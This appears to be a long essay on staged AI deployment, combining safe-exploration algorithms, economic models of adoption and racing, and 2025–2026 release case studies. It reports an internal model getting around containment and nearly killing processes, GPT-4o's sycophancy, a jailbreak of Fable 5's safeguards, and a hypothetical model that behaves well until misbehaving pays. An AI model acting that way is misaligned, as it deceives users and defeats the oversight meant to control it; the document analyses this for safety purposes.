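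1. The engineers supply a safety limit and at least one setting that they already know to be safe.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the result at every other setting, with a range of uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so the range is narrow near settings that the engineers have tried and wide far from them.
3. The algorithm counts a setting as safe only if even the pessimistic end of its range is within the limit.
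4. Among the safe settings, it picks out those that might turn out to be the best and those whose results might show that further settings are safe. It tries the one with the most uncertain result.
5. It updates the model and repeats the process with a safe set that has usually grown.

If u(x) is the highest level of harm that the model considers plausible at setting x, and J is the limit, the safe set is every x for which:

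u(x) ≤ J

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the method to the controllers of four-rotor drones. Badly chosen controller settings can crash a drone, so the search began from settings known to be safe.

In a simplified example, a company wants to raise the amount that its browser agent can spend without approval. It will accept at most 10 wrong purchases per 10,000 tasks, and it assumes that each extra $10 can add at most 3. It is confident that the rate is no higher than 3 with a spending limit of $10. The rate could then be as high as 6 at $20, 9 at $30 and 12 at $40, so the company may try $30 but not $40. If it finds that the rate at $30 is at most 5, the rate at $40 can be at most 8, so the company may try $40 next. If the measured upper estimate at $40 is also 8, the company has to stop there, because the rate at $50 could be 11.

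The weak point is the assumption that each $10 adds at most 3 to the rate. If fraudsters sell fake gift cards for $35, the rate could jump from 5 at $30 to 20 at $40, and the company would find this out by harming its users. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises existing methods for using such assumptions in a way that adds another critical number to choose. If the company sets this number too low, it will take dangerous steps, and if it sets it too high, it may never leave the first setting.

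SafeOpt works best for limits a developer can adjust gradually, such as spending, session length or the number of emails per day. It is much less useful for deciding whether to let an agent send email at all, because there is no nearby setting to learn from. Each trial also has to measure the harm fairly precisely, which can take hundreds of thousands of tasks when failures are rare. Finally, a setting that is safe "with high probability" may be enough for a drone but not for a system whose worst failure is irreversible.

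The method also requires a setting that is safe enough for a first deployment. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) propose that developers widen a model's exposure to the world gradually as evidence of its safety accumulates. But they warn that if a model is capable enough and poorly enough aligned with what people want, even a small, restricted deployment could pose an extreme risk. In that case, the developer has to go back to the laboratory instead of deploying the model.

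### OpenAI's long-running internal model

In July 2026 OpenAI described how it responded after its long-running internal model got around restrictions meant to contain it. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the work, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

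OpenAI then recreated a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no successful serious attempts to get round the safeguards. It also reported that models that did better on the new tests behaved more safely in real use.

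The account is good evidence that a small, closely watched deployment can reveal failures that tests have missed and that a company can act on them. It is much weaker evidence about how safe the model was afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say how many people used the model or how many tasks it did, before or after the pause, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. Several weeks without a serious incident might represent 100 long tasks or 10,000. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% in the first case and 0.03% in the second, assuming the monitor missed nothing.

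OpenAI also doesn't report how many cases it replayed, how often the monitor caught unwanted actions or how often it raised false alarms. OpenAI used the incidents to design the safeguards and then tested them on some of the same situations, which probably makes them look better than they would on new ones. It had no comparison group of similar tasks running with the old safeguards during the same weeks, so changes in the model, the monitor and the users' own caution could all have contributed to the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that the model would not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay.

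One of the incidents that OpenAI rated as low in severity shows why a developer should define near misses beforehand. The model issued a command that would have shut down every program it was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. This did no harm, but the command would have run on a faster machine, so a developer who counts near misses should record the incident as more serious than its result.

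The new monitor also lets users resume the model after a pause if the alarm seems false. Users know their own tasks best, but they also want them finished, so in a pilot someone else should check a sample of these decisions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Nearly all the evidence before the launch had been favourable.

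OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured flattery, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update.

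User approval was a poor measure of safety because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The company was therefore checking the update partly with the kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem. A larger A/B test would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, but no more information about the harm.

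OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, the company saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

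OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in about a day. If it had paused at 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have used the new version. Their complaints might well have revealed the problem, although the earlier test group's approval of it makes this less certain. The withdrawal went fairly well because OpenAI still had the old version and could apply a quick partial remedy while restoring it. Other developers should have both ready before a launch. At 60 million tasks a month, the browser agent would do another 2 million during a 24-hour withdrawal.

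OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and A/B results are good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and, in some cases, an early trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. The promise to act on judgement would be easier to keep with a specific rule. For example, if two of ten expert testers object to a model's behaviour, the company could delay the launch until it has built and run a test for that behaviour.

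### How different failures show themselves

The long-running model left a record of forbidden actions, and a person who read one whole sequence could see that something had gone wrong. A single confirmed case was a good reason to pause. With GPT-4o, many of the flattering replies would have looked friendly on their own. The problem was how often the model agreed with people and what it agreed with them about, and the people affected could not be relied on to notice or report it.

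A developer has to compare versions to catch a fault like GPT-4o's. It could have the old and new models answer the same 1,000 past messages in which users describe a bad plan. Graders who don't know which model wrote each reply would then count the endorsements. If the old model endorsed 20 plans and the new one 60, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. No user would see the replies, so the developer could run this test before the launch. The expert testers' vague unease was useful because it suggested what to test for.

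| Kind of failure | How it shows itself | A rule that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets round a restriction | In the full record of one task | Pause after one confirmed case |
| A model's manner changes for the worse | In the average over many replies, while users may be pleased | Pause if independent graders find a higher rate than for the old version |
| An attacker spreads misuse over many requests | In patterns across requests and accounts | Pause the accounts involved when linked alerts reach a set number |
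| Harm appears late | In complaints or damage after the pilot has ended | Delay the next expansion until a follow-up check of early users |

No list of rules will cover every failure. A reviewer should therefore be able to pause a pilot over something that isn't on the list, and whoever restarts it should have to explain why in writing.

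## Deciding whether to take the next step or wait

A good pilot of the browser agent can justify giving that agent to more people. It is less clear what the company can infer from the pilot when deciding whether to release the next version, which may run on a much more capable model.

### The argument from continuity

OpenAI has made the best-known case for using each AI system to learn how to make the next one safe. In early 2025, it wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every mental task, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI being one of them.

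If progress comes in jumps, a developer can learn little about a dangerous system from today's systems, and can practice only by treating weak systems more cautiously than they require. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the next, so the developer can prepare for the next one by learning from problems users run into now. In that case, OpenAI argued, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious approach. OpenAI's *Ten years* calls iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions.

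OpenAI can accept the argument without releasing every model. It said that future models might be too risky to release in the usual way, in which case it might limit them to trusted users or release tools the AI had built instead of the AI itself.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and took part in the decisions about GPT-2, praised most of the document but said it misdescribed that release (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which was already iterative deployment. Brundage said none of that caution depended on expecting a sudden jump.

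Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the document made concerns look alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The burden of proof matters because a system that is probably safe can still be too risky to deploy. Without further evidence, the company in the browser-agent example should hold its agent back, even though there is an 80% chance that it has no serious flaw.

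Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. His warning applies even if progress is perfectly smooth, because the first users meet each new problem before the developer has learned from it. A small pilot exposes fewer people but doesn't remove the risk.

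In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current systems but thinks there have already been several jumps, possibly including GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He expects the most important jumps to come later, when a new capability both defeats the existing safeguards and makes their failure more dangerous. He thinks iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

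OpenAI has partly moved towards this view. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says that studying safety empirically can help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

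Even continuous progress can be too fast to learn from. If a developer needs six months to turn a failure into a tested safeguard but releases a much stronger model every three months, each model goes out before safeguards against the previous model's failures are ready.

### How much the old evidence is worth

The dispute is partly about a quantity that a developer can try to estimate. Let *r* be the probability that the evidence from the old model applies to the new one. If it applies, the chance of a serious flaw is the same as it was for the old model after its pilot. If it doesn't, the developer is back to the estimate it had before any pilot:

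Chance of a flaw in the new model = r × (chance after the old pilot) + (1 − r) × (chance without a pilot)

A clean result from the volunteer pilot would lower the chance of a flaw in the browser agent from 20% to about 5%, and release is worthwhile if that chance is below 14.3%. The company could release a new version without another pilot if *r* were at least 0.39, which is a modest requirement for a minor update. But if the new version could do three times as much damage, the company would at best break even, and only if *r* were 1.

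The formula also supports Trager's point only in part. If each small update has a 95% chance of preserving the evidence, *r* is still 0.40 after 18 updates, but it falls to 0.38 after 19. A developer that makes many small changes still has to renew its evidence from time to time, because small changes can add up to a large one.

### Lessons that carry over and lessons that may not

The value of *r* varies by lesson and is probably highest for lessons about people and organisations. Spammers wanted to sell dubious medical products before GPT-3 existed, and a better model won't change that. If users can't find the button for reporting a harmful answer, or if nobody reads the reports at weekends, the problem will persist with the next model unless the company fixes it.

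A safeguard's weaknesses are more likely than its strengths to carry over to a stronger model. A filter that misses harmful requests written in Welsh will miss them whichever model it is used with, but a safeguard that held against a weak model may not hold against a stronger one.

Some failures appear only when a model has an ability that earlier models lacked. The models before OpenAI's long-running model gave up when the sandbox blocked them, so thousands of sessions with them could have made the sandbox look secure. OpenAI found the problem by running the new model. This supports careful deployment, but it is also evidence against relying on earlier models' records to judge a new one.

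Lessons from an earlier deployment can mislead when the stakes are higher, even if the model behaves exactly as before. An assistant that misreads one instruction in 1,000 is useful for drafting emails, since the user reads each draft. The same error rate could be unacceptable in an agent that orders drugs for a hospital, so the earlier decision to accept that rate doesn't carry over.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well until it has enough to gain from misbehaving. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 15% chance that its model has an ordinary flaw, which a pilot would reveal 80% of the time, and a 5% chance that the model will misbehave only when it has much more to gain than it ever does in the pilot. Ignoring false alarms, a clean pilot lowers the chance of an ordinary flaw to 3.4%. The chance of the second problem rises slightly, to 5.7%, because a model of that kind always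 passes. The second problem's share of the total risk therefore grows from a quarter to more than 60%.

More use without incidents under the same conditions wouldn't help. The problem can arise even if the model isn't plotting anything. For example, an agent with a $50 spending limit may never be given a task in which cheating would achieve much.

A developer can look for this problem by creating situations in which a model seems to have something to gain by misbehaving, like the decoys OpenAI placed around its hacking tests, though the model may recognise that it is being tested. The developer can also tell a copy of the model to misbehave and check whether the safeguards stop it. This shows how much the developer is relying on the model's good behaviour, which is useful to know even if nobody can tell whether that behaviour will last.

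### The value of waiting when a step is irreversible

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible decisions in a 1974 paper about developing natural land. They showed that if better information will arrive later, an irreversible step has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on that information. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping that chance open "quasi-option value".

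Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The model has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case publishing would bring 10 points of benefit a year. If it is flawed, publishing would bring 30 points of harm a year. Only two years matter, and everyone will know after the first whether the model is sound. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points a year on average, or 4 in total. Waiting a year allows the developer to publish only if the model is sound, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

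If the developer could withdraw the model after a year, starting at once would be worth 2 points in the first year and 8 in the second. If the developer could learn the truth only through the model's use, it would learn nothing by waiting a year, so it would just publish a year late and gain 2 points.

| Plan | Value if the truth emerges with time | Value if the truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
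| Start now and withdraw the model if it is flawed | 10 | 10 |
| Start now with no way to withdraw it | 4 | 4 |
| Wait a year | 8 | 2 |

A small pilot can recover most of what the developer loses in the last row. Suppose the developer gives the weights to 1% of eventual users, who don't pass them on, and learns from the results whether the model has a serious flaw. Even if the developer can never get those copies back, the plan is worth almost 8 points. If the pilot catches only 80% of serious flaws, the plan is still worth about 6.8. The case for a pilot is therefore strongest when a full release is irreversible and waiting alone would teach little.

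### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

Economists have reached different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn whether a technology is disastrous as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives at random, at a rate of λ per year. It damages every sector that uses the technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Each of those sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

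Every year without a disaster is good news, so μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ, the probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, starts at 20%. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%. It falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

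A sector should switch when:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss if the sector can't switch back)

The least vulnerable sectors therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up as μ falls. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement justifies a longer wait because the possible damage grows with the technology's power. It also makes distant output so valuable that a short delay loses relatively little. When the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

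These delays are long partly because the example also assumes that the two technologies start out equally good. Sectors gain nothing from switching at first, so with 2.6% improvement even the least vulnerable ones wait about 18 years. A technology that was clearly better from the start would justify earlier use.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Firms may even adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. One remedy they propose is to let sectors with low potential damage adopt freely while the others wait. These findings are a reason not to start pilots with the most eager customers.

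### Gans's case for learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI. His model has two periods. A planner chooses how widely people use AI in the first, from none (*x* = 0) to full use (*x* = 1). If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period is *x*. When no harm appears, the planner's estimate of the chance that AI is harmful falls from μ to:

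μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

The estimate stays the same with no use and falls to zero with full use. Gans compares this with Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", that a laboratory has a fixed chance of finding the harm however many people use AI.

For example, suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the planner gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. Without any chance to learn, the planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. The table shows the best level of use in the first period when that probability is just below or just above 25%, assuming a laboratory would find half of all harms.

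| How the planner learns | Best early use if the chance of harm is 20% | Best early use if it is 27% |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Through use, and use is reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Through use, and use is irreversible | 69% | 45% |
| In the laboratory, and use is reversible | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory, and use is irreversible | 0% | 0% |

Learning through use makes a pessimistic planner more willing to deploy early, because early use also provides information. If use is irreversible, an optimistic planner becomes more cautious, since some restraint limits the damage if the news is bad. When the learning happens in a laboratory, early use provides no extra information, so an optimist who can't reverse a mistake should wait for the results. This is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's advice.

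The high levels of early use follow from the assumption that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of full use. A trial with 1% of users would then have only a 1% chance of revealing the harm. If a well-designed pilot of that size had an 80% chance, the best plan for the pessimist who can't reverse a mistake would be worth at least 0.50 points instead of 0.07. Only 1% of users would face the early risk, instead of 45%. Gans's argument supports using AI to learn about it, but not necessarily using it widely.

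Wide use may still be necessary to learn about effects that depend on scale. Gans gives the example of schools, where generative AI may at first make assessment harder and demotivate students, but later give them new and personalised ways to learn. A laboratory test would show the direct effect but not how teachers and students adapt. Someone who acted only on laboratory results might delay a harmless product.

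So each model fits some harms better than others. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution is the better guide when an agent might break into a hospital's computers, because engineers can test for that ability without letting anyone use the agent, and a break-in could do lasting damage. Developers can find out whether people will hand too many decisions to the agent only by letting people use it, and they can usually add limits later. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that learning through use might justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave the question for future work.

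### Later work on speed and waiting

*Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, combines the two kinds of learning. Some side effects may appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough, so neither rapid expansion nor waiting with no users would reveal them. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that knows less than the company does and can't be sure how much harm the company ignores. They prove that an adjustable cap on how far the technology may expand in each period gives the best worst-case guarantee.

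The cap works because the company remains free to go more slowly. If it receives bad news that the regulator hasn't seen, it may hold back, which also benefits society. A tax that penalised the company for approaching the cap could discourage useful expansion. The rule that the number of users may at most double every four weeks is a small version of such a cap, provided the developer revises it as evidence comes in. The proof doesn't show how high the cap should be, and the paper leaves the question of who should set it to democratic debate.

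Waiting can also give researchers time to make a system safer, as well as learn how dangerous it is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows how much this depends on the productivity of safety research. In his scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months before a rival might overtake it, so it runs out of time if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

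Gan's most useful result is that a company can first put all its computing power into safety and then follow its original development path. Because its computing power keeps growing, development later needs a smaller share of it, which leaves more for safety. One version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The 75% is a judgement by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the figures are more useful for understanding how the trade-off works than for estimating its size.

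Gan also separates the danger of keeping a model in use from the danger of building a stronger one. Pausing development stops only the second, so a developer that postpones its next model still has to monitor and repair the one its customers are using.

### What rivals do in the meantime

All these calculations change if a competitor is about to release something similar. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models a firm deciding whether to adopt AI, accounts for competition by subtracting one penalty from the value of waiting and another from the value of a pilot. In the published-weights example, waiting was worth 4 points more than publishing at once, so a penalty on waiting of more than 4 points would reverse the decision.

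Sales lost by waiting are a cost to the company, but society may lose very little if customers buy an equally safe product from a rival. The loss is more serious if the rival is careless, because the careful developer would have no users to learn from, while the rival would collect the evidence and might keep it secret. Waiting also prevents less harm than it seems to if the rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway.

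But early release can make the rival hurry. Mowshowitz describes the launch of ChatGPT as a starting gun, after which spending on AI and interest in it grew greatly. No incident log from ChatGPT would record that effect, yet it may have influenced safety more than anything OpenAI learned from the chats. How much difference the launch made is uncertain, since another company might have launched a popular chatbot soon afterwards anyway.

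Company leaders say they feel this pressure. In a joint statement that Clark reproduces, leading figures in AI argue that the world may need the option to buy time, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined.

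*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses that reply to introduce a model of two firms whose development work could cause a disaster that ends both their profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until the disaster happens. The same can happen if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop.

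Their later model allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let safety improve at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Two evenly matched firms, starting with no more capability than safety research can handle, both do better by keeping pace with safety if:

yearly risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g) × (yearly growth in profits when both race)

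For example, if racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety improves at half their top speed, they should advance only as fast as safety does once the risk of disaster from racing reaches 10% a year. They may still race, because a firm that pulls ahead alone gains more than one that advances with its rival. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. This analysis includes only lost profits in the cost of a disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier.

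Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced systems for a while. A public release can prompt rivals to speed up, but a quiet internal pilot may do the same if a rival suspects a secret lead. A developer could reduce both risks by telling regulators and competitors what the system can do and how it failed, without selling access to it. Sharing failures would also help a company that waits learn some of what it would otherwise miss.

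### Choosing what to do next

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | What competition changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | The pilot was large enough to put serious failures below a limit set in advance. The next users and tasks resemble those in the pilot, the model is the same or nearly so, and the developer can still withdraw it. | A rival's release is not evidence that this system is safe. |
| Repeat the pilot elsewhere | The result was good, but an important group, task or condition was missing, or the next model has new abilities or permissions. | A second small pilot usually gives up less of a lead than a full pause. |
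| Strengthen safeguards | The pilot revealed a failure with a known cause, and the developer has a remedy that it can test on new cases. | Rivals may have the same flaw, so the developer should warn them once it has a remedy. |
| Wait | The worst plausible harm is irreversible and even a small pilot could cause it, or laboratory work will probably answer the question soon. | Waiting achieves less if a careless rival will release a similar system anyway, and more if this release would make rivals hurry. |

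A developer should first consider the reasons for waiting, because a good average result can't make up for a serious risk of irreversible harm. If none of them applies, the developer can look for failures that need fixing, then for gaps in the evidence, and expand only if it finds neither. The same result can support different decisions for different permissions. A month without failures might justify offering the browser agent to twice as many shoppers, but not giving it access to bank accounts until it is better protected against hijacking.

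Waiting needs as much planning as a pilot. The developer should write down what it expects to learn or repair, who will do the work and when it will decide again. If the work has produced nothing by then, another delay of the same kind probably won't help. The developer may then need to try a different line of research, run a much narrower pilot or abandon the product.

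## How AI companies have ordered their releases

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, and each gave some people access before others. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is trying to learn from a staged release like this, but it helps to ask what the company wanted to find out, who bore the risk, what it measured, what it changed afterwards and what else it stood to gain.

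### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

On April 7 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a selected group of organisations but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The group was meant to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals had a model as capable. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

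The main purpose was to give defenders time, but Anthropic also learned that the partners found flaws faster than people could deal with them, which no laboratory test could have shown. After the first weeks, Anthropic reported that progress in software security had once depended on finding flaws, but now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic responded by releasing a product that suggests patches and beginning talks about reviewing and patching open-source software on a much larger scale.

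Unlike the partners, the people who rely on their software had not agreed to take part. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The software already had the flaws, so the extra risk came from more people knowing about each flaw before anyone had fixed it.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. This quadrupled the group in eight weeks, the same pace as the limit suggested earlier for the browser agent. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, so they made the group more representative of the organisations that need protection.

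Neither the two groups of security teams nor Anthropic's own staff could show whether the model would be safe with the public. The staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, according to Anthropic's risk report on the model.

### Trying the safeguards on Opus 4.7

Anthropic used a weaker model to learn how safeguards would work with ordinary users. In April it said it would keep Mythos Preview restricted and try new protections against hacking on less capable models first. The following week it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, with safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk requests. Anthropic said that what it learned from using these safeguards would help it work towards a broad release of models in Mythos's class.

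This release by Anthropic is one of the clearest cases in 2026 of a company using a release to answer a question about safety. Anthropic announced the order of its releases beforehand, named what it was testing and said which later decision the results would inform. To limit possible harm further, it had experimented during training with specifically reducing the model's hacking abilities. Security professionals doing legitimate work were the people most likely to suffer from a mistake, and they could apply to a new verification programme.

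The results are much harder to judge. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 about eight weeks later, it described the new classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones. It included no figures from Opus 4.7 in the announcement, such as how many requests the safeguards had blocked or how many of those were harmless. Outsiders therefore can't tell what difference the earlier experiment made to the decision.

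### Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users

On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners without the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic also planned a version for a small number of biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the hacking safeguards still on.

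If Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts both harmless and dangerous requests, so it is a useful measure of inconvenience but not a false-alarm rate. The rate also varies widely between users. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to hand over most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist might get the weaker model far more often than a novelist would.

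Anthropic's strongest evidence that the safeguards would hold came from a bug bounty in which outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none. By the rule of three, that result would still be compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 330 hours or so of similar effort. The public can easily spend far more time on a popular model than the testers did, although most people are less skilled. Anthropic also acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing.

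On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it judged its safeguards good enough. The earlier statement may have meant safeguards that were both strong and precise, whereas Fable 5's were strong but deliberately imprecise. Anthropic said it had put speed and safety first and accepted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests. It may also have finished important tests during that week. Anthropic had not published a standard beforehand, so nobody outside the company could check whether the safeguards had met one.

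Anthropic based another part of the schedule on computing capacity, not safety. It included Fable 5 in its subscriptions until June 22 and planned to charge separately for it from June 23, because it didn't know whether it had enough capacity. It aimed to restore the model to subscriptions when it had more.

### The suspension in June

Fable 5 was available for three days. On June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

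The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) assesses how serious this was by comparing Fable 5 with other models on the same problems. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

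Comparing models in this way is a good method because a bypass matters most when it gives an attacker something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic attributes the result to how it sets its classifiers, which block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. It says the Amazon researchers bypassed the block on requests in this margin but not on the dangerous ones. If so, the suspension prevented little harm. But Anthropic is assessing a report about its own product, and the government may have had reasons that Anthropic doesn't describe.

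Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. As with the repairs that OpenAI tested on its long-running internal model, this figure shows that the company fixed a failure it already knew about, but it is little help in predicting the next one. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't report how much more often, so its customers couldn't weigh the extra false alarms against the added protection.

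US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is an outside check, but without the testers' numbers it is hard to know how much the change improved the safeguards.

The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't cut off only them, so Americans lost access too. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards came back before the public one. Its return was probably easier because Anthropic knew exactly who those users were.

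Before the launch, Anthropic had concentrated on universal jailbreaks, but a much narrower jailbreak led to the suspension. The company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use and how easily someone could find it.

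### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI had been sorting users by trust since the spring. 9to5Mac mentions a restricted model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which came out before GPT-5.5. On May 7 OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who defend critical infrastructure. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) describes the three levels of access that resulted:

- Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards.
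- Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches.
- Approved specialists could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for authorised attacks on systems whose owners had agreed to them.

Anthropic later reorganised Glasswing in a similar way. Security teams now apply for one of three tiers, according to Anthropic (2026).

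Trusted access is mainly a way to protect the public while letting defenders work. It can also produce evidence, because the same model runs with different safeguards for different people. A developer could compare the groups on how often people succeed at legitimate tasks and how often reviewers find misuse. The comparison would have to allow for selection bias, since the groups contain different kinds of people.

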